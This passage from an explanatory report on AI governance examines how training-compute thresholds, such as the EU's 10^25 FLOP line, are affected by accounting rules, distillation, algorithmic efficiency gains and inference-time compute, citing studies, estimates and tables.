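The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but the second company added less than a third of the original compute. By these numbers alone, neither company would have the duties that apply above 10^25, although the Commission could still designate the model. The rule also leaves open whether several small modifications by the same company are added together.

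The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they do guide the European Commission's enforcement, which has included the power to fine since 2 August 2026. The Commission's website still listed the July 2025 text in late August 2026.

### Casper and colleagues' principles

The broad column in the ledger roughly follows Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They want to stop developers from moving work into whatever category a rule exempts, and propose seven principles:

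1. Count everything the developer spends on a model's development, including teachers, data preparation and discarded versions.
2. Exempt models and data that the developer obtained free from others.
3. Exempt work that only reduces risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require itemised reports that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which can trigger duties.
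7. Update the thresholds and counting standards regularly.

The sixth principle addresses substitution. A developer could stay under a compute threshold by paying people to write data, which is expensive but uses no computation, or under a spending threshold by generating data with a model, which is cheap but uses a great deal of computation.

The exemption for free resources can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. If the developer in the ledger had downloaded its teacher from another company, the broad total would fall to 1.02 × 10^26. If it had downloaded the older model as well, the total would be 7.2 × 10^25, even though the finished model would be identical. Casper and colleagues justify the exemption by arguing that anyone can already use open resources and that the compute behind them is often impossible to trace. To prevent abuse, they suggest still counting anything the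 same developer released openly within, for example, the previous six months.

Casper and colleagues disagree more sharply with the Commission about safety work. The Commission counts the compute used to train a model to refuse criminal requests, because that training changes the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues would exempt it so that a compute rule doesn't discourage safety measures. To qualify, the developer would have to show that the work didn't also make the model more capable, which may be difficult.

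Casper and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported a training cost of under $6 million. That figure left out the teacher, a model from DeepSeek's R1 series, and they conclude that the true cost was much greater. But R1 started from V3's pretrained base, so adding R1's entire cost would count that pretraining twice. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for a related model, R1-Zero, used a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. If V3's teacher was similar, counting its additional training would raise V3's compute by roughly 20 percent. DeepSeek had said that its figure also excluded earlier research and experiments, which might add more.

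### Epoch AI's objections

One of the three objections to compute-based policy in Epoch AI's article is that some computation improves a model far more than other computation. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48 percent. o1-high's reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The comparison is imperfect, because o1-high also spent longer on each question, and Epoch AI was guessing that OpenAI had built it from GPT-4o. In the better-documented case of R1-Zero, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning.

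Better accounting doesn't answer this objection. A regulator would see from an itemised report that reinforcement learning made up 15 percent of the ledger's broad total, but the threshold would still apply to that total. Weighting each item by its effect would require conversion rates between kinds of compute. Nobody has reliable rates, and they probably depend on how good the base model and reward model are.

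Epoch AI also objects that the usual count of pretraining and post-training leaves out distillation, synthetic data and reward models. Accounting can mostly fix this, because a developer can log these uses and a rule can include them. Some uses are hard to classify, such as having models generate practice tasks and marking schemes, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2, but they still run on chips that somebody pays for.

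A complete count, however, can put models that pose little risk over a threshold. If a teacher took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, every student it helped to train would exceed 10^26, including a weak one small enough for a phone. Regulators would have to examine such models or add a capability test to exclude them.

The remaining objection is that a model's abilities in use depend on more than its training. OpenAI's o3 performed significantly better with tools than without them, a difference that a measure of training compute can't capture because the training was the same. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing compute thresholds, found none that imposed a duty based on inference, the computation a model uses when it runs.

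Epoch AI thinks compute thresholds can still help to identify models that deserve scrutiny, if regulators regularly check that the count covers the main sources of capability. Its published estimates include pretraining and post-training compute but not the compute used to generate synthetic data, so a forecaster who uses them to resolve a question is applying a narrower definition than the Commission's.

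All of these rules also depend on honest records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the regimes it examined relied on companies' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. A broad rule makes checking harder. An outsider who knows how many chips a company ran, and for how long, can estimate the compute used in one large pretraining run. It is much harder to tell attempts generated for reinforcement learning from answers to customers, because the chips do the same kind of work for both.

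## Distillation and better algorithms: the same ability from less training compute

Developers get more ability from each FLOP every year, so even a complete and accurate training compute figure can lose its meaning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025, does much better on MMLU than GPT-3, although it took about the same compute to train. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates from this comparison that the compute needed for a given MMLU score has fallen by a factor of two to five each year. Some of that gain comes from better training methods and some from better data, including text written by other models.

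### How distillation works

In ordinary pretraining, a model might read "She poured herself a cup of" and have to predict the next word. If the document continues with "tea", training raises the probability of "tea" and lowers that of every other word, including "coffee", which would have been just as sensible. In distillation, the teacher model shows the student how likely each continuation is:

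1. The teacher reads the passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, such as 50 percent for "coffee", 30 percent for "tea" and small amounts for the rest.
2. The student reads the same passage and produces its own probabilities.
3. The training software measures the mismatch between the two lists.
4. It adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the mismatch, then moves on to the next token.

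With p for the teacher's probability and q for the student's, the usual measure of mismatch is a sum over all tokens in the vocabulary:

loss = −Σ p × log(q)

For a given teacher, the formula gives its lowest value when the two lists are identical. Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula, but p is 1 for the word in the document and 0 for all others, so each document shows only one of the possible continuations. A student would need about 230 similar sentences to estimate a 30 percent probability to within roughly three percentage points, whereas the teacher supplies the whole list at once.

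Companies that sell access to their models often return only text, not the full list of probabilities. Developers can still train a student on the teacher's written answers. Each token then carries less information, but the answers can include worked steps that most web pages leave out, and the developer can choose the questions.

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, is a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters, and it took 3 percent as much compute to train.

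In its 2025 report on its R1 model, DeepSeek tested distillation on reasoning. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and that model scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition. A Qwen base model of the same size scored 47.0 percent when DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning to it directly for more than 10,000 steps.

How much compute distillation saves depends on whether the total includes training the teacher. Training DistilBERT took about 3 percent of the compute used to train its teacher, BERT, so counting both models gives a total 3 percent higher than for BERT alone. If a developer made ten such students and divided the teacher's compute among them, each would count as 13 percent of BERT's total.

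Published totals typically leave out the teacher's compute, so distillation looks like an improvement in efficiency. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer uses one model to train another. By that estimate, a student trained with 10^25 FLOP could be as capable as a model trained from scratch with 10^26.

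If the strongest existing model took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation can reproduce its ability with less compute. Unlike better algorithms, though, distillation doesn't by itself show anyone how to build a stronger model with the same 10^25 FLOP. Someone first has to train a teacher model with a large amount of compute, so a compute threshold may still cover the teacher even if it misses all the students later trained with less.

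### Effective compute

Researchers combine spending and efficiency in a single number called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

If efficiency improves by a constant factor g each year, the gain after t years is g^t. For example, gpt-oss-20b came out about five years after GPT-3, so if g is 3, each FLOP used to train it was equivalent to 3^5, or 243, FLOP in 2020. Its training compute of roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP would then be equivalent to about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2020.

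That result is very sensitive to g. Epoch AI's range of two to five for this comparison gives an effective compute from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, a difference of almost a factor of 100 for the same actual training compute.

Effective compute is also hard to check because it refers to a model that nobody built. No developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP with the methods of 2020, so researchers have to estimate the result by extrapolating from smaller models.

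### How a fixed threshold erodes

The same arithmetic shows how a fixed compute threshold loses its meaning. Suppose a legislature chooses 10^26 FLOP because of what models trained with that much compute can do. After t years, a developer can match those models with

10^26 ÷ g^t

*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) cites published estimates of g ranging from 3 to 60. The table also includes 6, Epoch AI's estimate from its work on combining benchmarks, and 16, a middle estimate from the study that produced the 60.

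| Yearly factor g | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Two years later, matching the original models would still take a thousand A100 chips more than 13 months at full speed if g is 3, but about a day if g is 60.

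Eventually, a single chip could train a model to match one that originally took 10^26 FLOP. An A100 running at full speed for a year performs about 10^22 FLOP. That would be enough after a little over eight years of progress if g, the factor by which the required compute falls each year, is 3, or after about two and a quarter years if g is 60. This ignores memory, which would be a serious obstacle on one chip. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governance based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett concludes that a limit on training compute has to come down as methods improve.

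### Why estimates of g differ

The estimate of 3 covers only pretraining and comes from a 2024 study of hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training.

For a given benchmark score, Scher identifies each model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through those models' compute and release dates. The slope of the line gives g for that score. Across a dozen score levels, the yearly factors ranged from about 2 to nearly 30,000, with a median of 16. An average of the levels, weighted by Scher's judgement, was 57, which Scher rounds to 60.

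The figure of nearly 30,000 came from models released within seven months of one another. Over such short periods, small differences between models produce enormous yearly rates. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

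Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that Scher's results depended heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, models that many people think used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and got 44 instead of 57, while the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his objection was wrong but still thought the estimates were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. He also thought 3 was too low, and predicted that the compute needed for one particular score would fall roughly thirteenfold over the year to September 2026.

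The two studies also measure different things. Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. Developers who are catching up can distil from the leader's model, and they know the goal is achievable. Progress at the frontier is how much the strongest models would improve through better methods if compute stayed the same.

Catch-up progress is the more relevant of the two for a fixed threshold, because a regulator needs to know which capabilities models below the threshold can match. But its rate is very uncertain. Scher's overall estimate for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80 percent chance of the true value lying between 2 and 200.

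Estimates can also differ within a single paper. Epoch AI's main statistical method gave a yearly factor of 6, but another statistical method gave 20, and a more direct comparison of models gave 10. Statistical methods often assume that all developers have equally good training techniques at any given time, which is clearly false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best techniques, these methods can attribute some of the effect of one to the other.

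Close agreement between estimates isn't always reassuring either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply the compute needed for a given ability halves every six to eight months, or a g of about 3 to 4. One is based on the training compute of past models, another on the falling prices of open models, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

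Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, including gains from post-training, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs don't seem different enough to explain such a large factor. Epoch AI thinks that better data, including synthetic data and distillation, explains part of it, and that some algorithmic improvements have a larger effect at larger scale.

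### Gains that appear only at large scale

An improvement is scale-dependent if its benefit changes with the amount of training compute. Suppose that with an old method, the part of the loss that training can reduce falls in proportion to C^−α, where C is training compute. With a new method it falls faster, in proportion to C^−β. Training with the new method then gives the same loss as the old method would with

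k × C^(β/α)

where k is a constant. If α is 0.08 and β is 0.10, the exponent β/α is 1.25. The efficiency gain is this quantity divided by C, so it grows in proportion to C^0.25, and every tenfold increase in compute makes the gain about 1.8 times larger.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found this pattern when they compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. They trained small models of both kinds and measured the compute each needed to reach a given loss. Transformers were 7.9 times more efficient at reaching an easy loss target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. Most of the later improvements they tested, such as better activation functions, gave less than a twofold gain, which barely changed with scale.

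Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They estimated a 3,360-fold total efficiency gain since 2012, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study. The switch to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla balance between parameters and training text for 3.7, and everything else they included for a combined 2.6.

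The study's largest model had only 29 million parameters, so applying its results to models trained with 10^26 FLOP requires a long extrapolation. The study also stopped at 2023 and did not cover reinforcement learning. Its results are good evidence that some gains depend on scale, but weaker evidence about how large those gains are at 10^26 FLOP.

The effect of scale is less clear for mixture-of-experts. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate how the design's benefit might grow with scale. In that example, it improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test the design properly, so they used a constant factor of 2 from earlier research.

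That choice affects the measured rate of progress. If developers keep training larger mixture-of-experts transformers, efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 compared with dense transformers. Developers use the same methods in both cases, so a figure for effective compute means little unless it comes with both the older method and the reference date.

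Scale dependence also affects how quickly a fixed threshold erodes. When developers adopt a better method, the compute needed to match an old 10^26 model falls once, then stays the same until they find another improvement. If researchers estimate g from models that are getting larger every year, some of the growth they measure comes from the increase in size, so they will overestimate how quickly the threshold erodes.

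Davidson argues that this error is small when companies compare their methods often. Suppose a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the gain appears to be a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of size, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is a factor of 2.5. The error can be much larger in comparisons that span a decade, such as those between transformers and LSTMs.

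### Anthropic's disclosure

Developers rarely publish the compute behind their best models, so outsiders have had to estimate the size of these gains. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses to train Claude. Most of the 2026 models, including some frontier ones, used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less.

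According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms as well as more compute. McCandlish expects that progress could speed up even without much larger training runs as AI does more of the research on algorithms. McCandlish therefore wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research, alongside a lower compute threshold.

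The same day, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the stronger claim that algorithms had been the main source of recent gains in capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He also thought that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever training a single model with more than 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on the speed of its research.

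McCandlish's post doesn't name the models or give a total for any of them. A small model such as Claude Haiku 5.5 also counts as much as a flagship toward "most", so the strongest models could all be exceptions.

The post doesn't give a counting rule either. McCandlish's later clarification about reinforcement learning, which backslashN reports, doesn't settle whether the figures include teacher models, synthetic data or the training of earlier versions. A broader count could move some of Anthropic's models above the threshold, as it did for the invented model in the previous section.

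Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, reads the disclosure narrowly. Nesov thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. The models below the threshold would then include Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0. Even on this reading, Nesov's earlier guess that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations was much too high.

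Others thought the consequences were worse for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. backslashN discussed Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in algorithms, which assumes that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A assumes, smaller clusters that nobody monitors become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier and that a pause in AI development could not last as long.

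Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and newer methods are three times as efficient. Matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching the stronger Fable 5.2 would take more. The threshold would barely cover a new model as capable as Fable 5.0, and another improvement in efficiency would bring such a model below it.

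### The advantage of the largest developers

Better algorithms don't necessarily help small developers catch up, because large developers can use them too. If a new method makes everyone's training three times as efficient, a company with 100 times as much compute as its rival keeps the same lead in effective compute. If the method works better at larger scale, the lead grows. With the exponent of 1.25 from the earlier example, a lead of 100 times in training compute becomes a lead of about 316 times in effective compute.

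Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that the models with the most training compute could remain the most capable, even as the compute needed for any given ability falls. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency by only about 20 times, less than chips improved over the same period. Developers who train the largest models gained far more from better algorithms.

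Training compute is a better guide to ability when developers use similar methods. GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute, so Grok 4's larger total did not make it a better model. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though Anthropic can't see their data. If that is true, a rival's model could use more than the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and still be weaker than a Claude model that used less.

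A company's total supply of compute may also be a better guide than the amount it uses to train one model. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company with many chips can use them to find better methods, then train a frontier model with less than 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold for individual models would not reflect its advantage in compute.

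The advantage of large developers also matters less if a law targets an absolute level of danger. By the time a small developer can match an old 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP, the leaders may be far ahead, but the small developer's model will be as dangerous as those the threshold originally covered.

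## Inference-time compute: ability that depends on how long a model runs

On many tasks, a finished model does better when it runs for longer, so it has no single level of ability, even if everyone agrees on its training compute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures the length of task that a model has an 80 percent chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that on narrow cybersecurity tasks, this length was about 2 hours for the best models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million.

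### Ways to use more computation

The simplest method is to have the model reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps before it answers. This lets it break a problem into parts and find its own mistakes. OpenAI's o1 introduced this kind of "reasoning model" in late 2024. Models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues in *How well does RL scale?* (2025) that this training helps mostly by making the reasoning longer, and that it improves answers of a fixed length much less.

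A user can also run the model many times on the same problem and choose among the answers. If a program can check the answers, for example by running code against tests, the user keeps one that passes. Otherwise the user can take a vote by keeping the most common answer. Voting raised the score that settled a well-known forecast about the MATH benchmark. It helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right 5 percent of the time and gives the same wrong answer 30 percent of the time, extra votes make that wrong answer more likely to win.

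Search applies the same idea to partial solutions. The software generates several possible next steps, estimates how promising each one is, and explores the best ones further. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network chose moves without searching. By the usual rating formula, the version without search would beat the full version in about one game in 200,000.

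Developers also build teams of agents, models that work in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. One agent divides up a task, and others work on the parts or check the results. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that a single task can involve hundreds of model calls, each with its own long reasoning.

### Twenty attempts at a 5 percent chance

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

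1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 5 percent success rate and 20 attempts, this gives

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Sixty attempts would raise the chance to 95 percent. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses this formula and assumes a perfect checker. If the checker instead accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of wrong ones, about one in six accepted answers will be wrong.

A bigger problem is that a benchmark's average success rate hides differences between tasks. Suppose a model averages 5 percent because it has a 10 percent chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Twenty attempts at each task would solve about 44 percent of the tasks, not the 64 percent that the formula gives when applied to the average, and no number of attempts would solve more than half. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that using the average in this way overstates the benefit of repetition even when the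 attempts at each task are independent.

Most benchmarks contain some problems that the model has a tiny but nonzero chance of solving. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) plotted success against the number of attempts, k, and found that a form of power law often fitted the results. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially as k grows, but the average over all problems falls much more slowly because the hardest ones remain unsolved. If the share of unsolved problems falls in proportion to k^−α, halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, according to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026). When α is 0.3, each halving takes about ten times as many.

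Attempts by the same model also tend to fail in the same way. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI submit up to 999 answers in each run. The software reported whether each answer was correct and prompted the model to refine a wrong answer or try something quite different. The run stopped if three answers in a row were essentially the same. Among runs that never solved the task, such repetition ended 99 percent on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and 86 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Few of these runs ran out of tokens. The attempts came one after another within a run, so fresh starts might vary more.

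### Ability as a curve

A test result therefore depends on the budget, and evaluators can plot it as a curve:

score(B) = share of tasks the model solves using at most B tokens each

If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the reported score is a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, estimated the budgets that published tests typically allow on five benchmarks and compared them with larger budgets. Where typical budgets varied, the table uses the highest.

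| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Increase in budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78-fold | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10-fold | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4-fold | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9-fold | 0.3 |
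| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625-fold | 0.3 |

The two gains of 0.3 points have different explanations. On HealthBench, more computation barely helped with this set-up, even when the budget was hundreds of times larger. On SWE-Bench Pro, the typical budget was already so large that the study less than doubled it. AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. This fits the small gains in the table because most of the improvement came within the typical budget. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain varied widely between models.

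With a fixed token budget, models run out of tokens on long tasks first. In software and cybersecurity, AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also make better use of large budgets, so testing with a small budget can hide progress. For models released over the year before AISI's analysis, the trend in the length of tasks they could complete was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

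Even a stated budget leaves open how to divide it among runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score was 42 percent with one long run and 61 percent with ten short ones. On FrontierMath, the ten short runs raised the average by only about 3 points, and three of the newer models did better with one long run.

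It also matters whether the budget is measured in tokens or money. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about equally well on The Last Ones with the same number of tokens. But GPT-5.5 costs four to five times less per token, as *How good is Mythos?* points out, so it would probably have done better if AISI had spent the same amount on each model. A claim about what a model can do should state the budget and its unit, the number of attempts, and whether anything checked the answers.

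### The argument against training-compute thresholds

If ability depends on the budget at use, a threshold on training compute may miss models that become dangerous when they run for long enough. Ord set out this argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). It has four premises:

1. More computation at use can make up for less training compute.
2. This continues to work over a very wide range, up to perhaps 10,000 times the usual inference.
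3. Somebody who cares about only a few tasks can afford such an increase.
4. Compute thresholds count training but not use.

It would follow that a model could stay below a threshold and still perform like one far above it. Ord suggests a rule of thumb for the size of the effect, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

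For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference, this gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10^27, which is above every threshold in force.

The last premise is correct for the thresholds in *Beyond Training*'s survey, none of which counts inference. The others need more testing.

### How far inference can replace training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement with much lower thresholds than those in current laws. It would require developers to declare training runs above 10^22 FLOP and get approval for them, and would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used public test results to examine whether inference could defeat these limits. The work was part of a MIRI fellowship, but the conclusions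 are the author's own.

To score 70 percent on the science test GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. Inference compute probably rose by less than 14-fold, since models with less training compute tend to be smaller and use fewer FLOP per token. Ruiloba Portilla gives the token ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, which is close to Ord's rule but doesn't match these token counts.

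This supports the premise that inference can replace some training. If the same rate held for larger gaps in training compute, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP could match one trained with 10^24 FLOP by using about 200 times as many tokens, and a 10^24 FLOP model could match a 10^27 FLOP model by using about 3,000 times as many.

But the rate doesn't seem to hold that far. In the test results that Ruiloba Portilla collected, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, scored higher on every benchmark at every reasoning setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from each increase in reasoning. On some easier tests the smaller model gained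 more, perhaps because a little extra reasoning was enough for it to solve most of the problems.

Ord had made a similar qualification from the start, noting that many methods reach a plateau that extra inference can't overcome, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the computation might waste most of it. He expected the plateaus to move, and pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. That comparison is between two different models, so it doesn't show that either would keep improving across the whole range.

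Ruiloba Portilla found, however, that the number of tokens at which models reach their best scores has generally risen over time. On AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training-compute thresholds remain useful but should allow for gains from inference. The data have two important gaps. They cover only single runs, whereas someone using a very large budget on one important task would probably make repeated attempts with a checker. And 70 percent on GPQA Diamond is a modest score, below the 77 percent that o1-high reached, so the exchange rate at that level is weak evidence of whether a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match the best models.

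*The Inference Gap* cites DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that training compute thresholds already miss some capable models. Caparelli Piochi puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of o1. This shows that a model below the threshold can be very capable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of inference compute, because o1 also reasons at length and OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute. DeepSeek may have had more efficient training methods.

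The evidence so far supports allowing for roughly a tenfold difference in training compute, far less than the thousandfold difference in Ord's example. In a revised version of the argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord writes that inference complicates thresholds rather than breaking them, and that models with more training compute also benefit from longer inference. The most capable models are therefore still likely to be above the threshold, although smaller ones may reach a fixed level of danger with enough inference.

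### Whether anyone would notice

A common reply to Ord's argument is that large-scale inference also needs a lot of chips, which regulators can find. *Beyond Training* points out that the cloud companies that rent out training clusters also run models for customers, so they could check who their customers are and keep records in both cases.

Whether someone's use of inference compute stands out depends on how many tasks they run. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a task of 50 million tokens takes at most about 10^19 FLOP. A single A100 chip could do that in about nine hours at full speed, if memory weren't a limit. Ten million such tasks would take 10^26 FLOP, as much as a very large training run. A company that replaced its research staff with such a model would therefore be easy to notice, but a criminal with one target would be hard to tell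 from any other customer.

A single task can be cheap to run. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had no active defenders. These models are among the strongest available, so the test doesn't show that a small model could do the same. But if a small model could do it at 100 times the cost, that would still be under $17,000.

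The premise that a few tasks are affordable therefore looks sound, and a few are enough for some kinds of misuse. Ord's example is someone seeking the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Inference is also easier to spread across many data centres than training is. *Beyond Training* assesses 20 ways to monitor or control inference and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but that none is adequate against a capable state running models on its own systems.

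Needing more inference limits how widely a model can be used. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks. A small model that must run much longer to match a large one would spread through the economy more slowly, and its users would have to buy enough computation for others to notice.

### Inference inside training

A developer can also run a model for a long time to produce better training data. Ord treats this as a separate case, because the improvement becomes part of the model and later users get it without the extra computation. The process is called iterated distillation and amplification:

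1. Give the model a large inference budget, so that it produces better answers than usual.
2. Train a new model to produce answers of that quality directly.
3. Repeat with the new model.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in this way. It played 25,000 games against itself using search, trained its network to predict the results of the search, and then repeated both steps. After 72 hours it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games it stopped improving.

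Ord notes that inference used during training counts as training compute under the EU's rules, so this route doesn't avoid a threshold as easily. Ord is mainly concerned about secrecy here. The EU's duties apply only once a company places a model on the European market, so a developer could repeat the process many times before outsiders learned how capable its models had become. The process could also keep a model below the threshold under a narrower counting rule that left out synthetic data.

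Go has an unambiguous winner, so it is easy to tell whether an answer is better, but much of the work people want from language models has no such test. In October 2025 Ord had not yet seen a company use the full loop successfully with language models. Ruiloba Portilla couldn't observe it directly either, but found that conditions for it were improving because inference was getting cheaper, which makes it cheaper to generate training data. The cost of running one widely used set of benchmarks at a given level of performance was falling by a median factor of 73 a year, though the estimate ranged from 27 to about 32,000 depending on the method.

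MIRI's proposal would also ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. A model with 10 billion active parameters uses about 8 × 10^10 FLOP to generate a token and learn from it, so it could train on roughly 1.25 trillion of its own tokens before reaching that limit. No one knows how much a small model can improve with that many tokens, but this matters more for MIRI's thresholds than any gain from longer reasoning after release.

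### Could a threshold combine training and inference?

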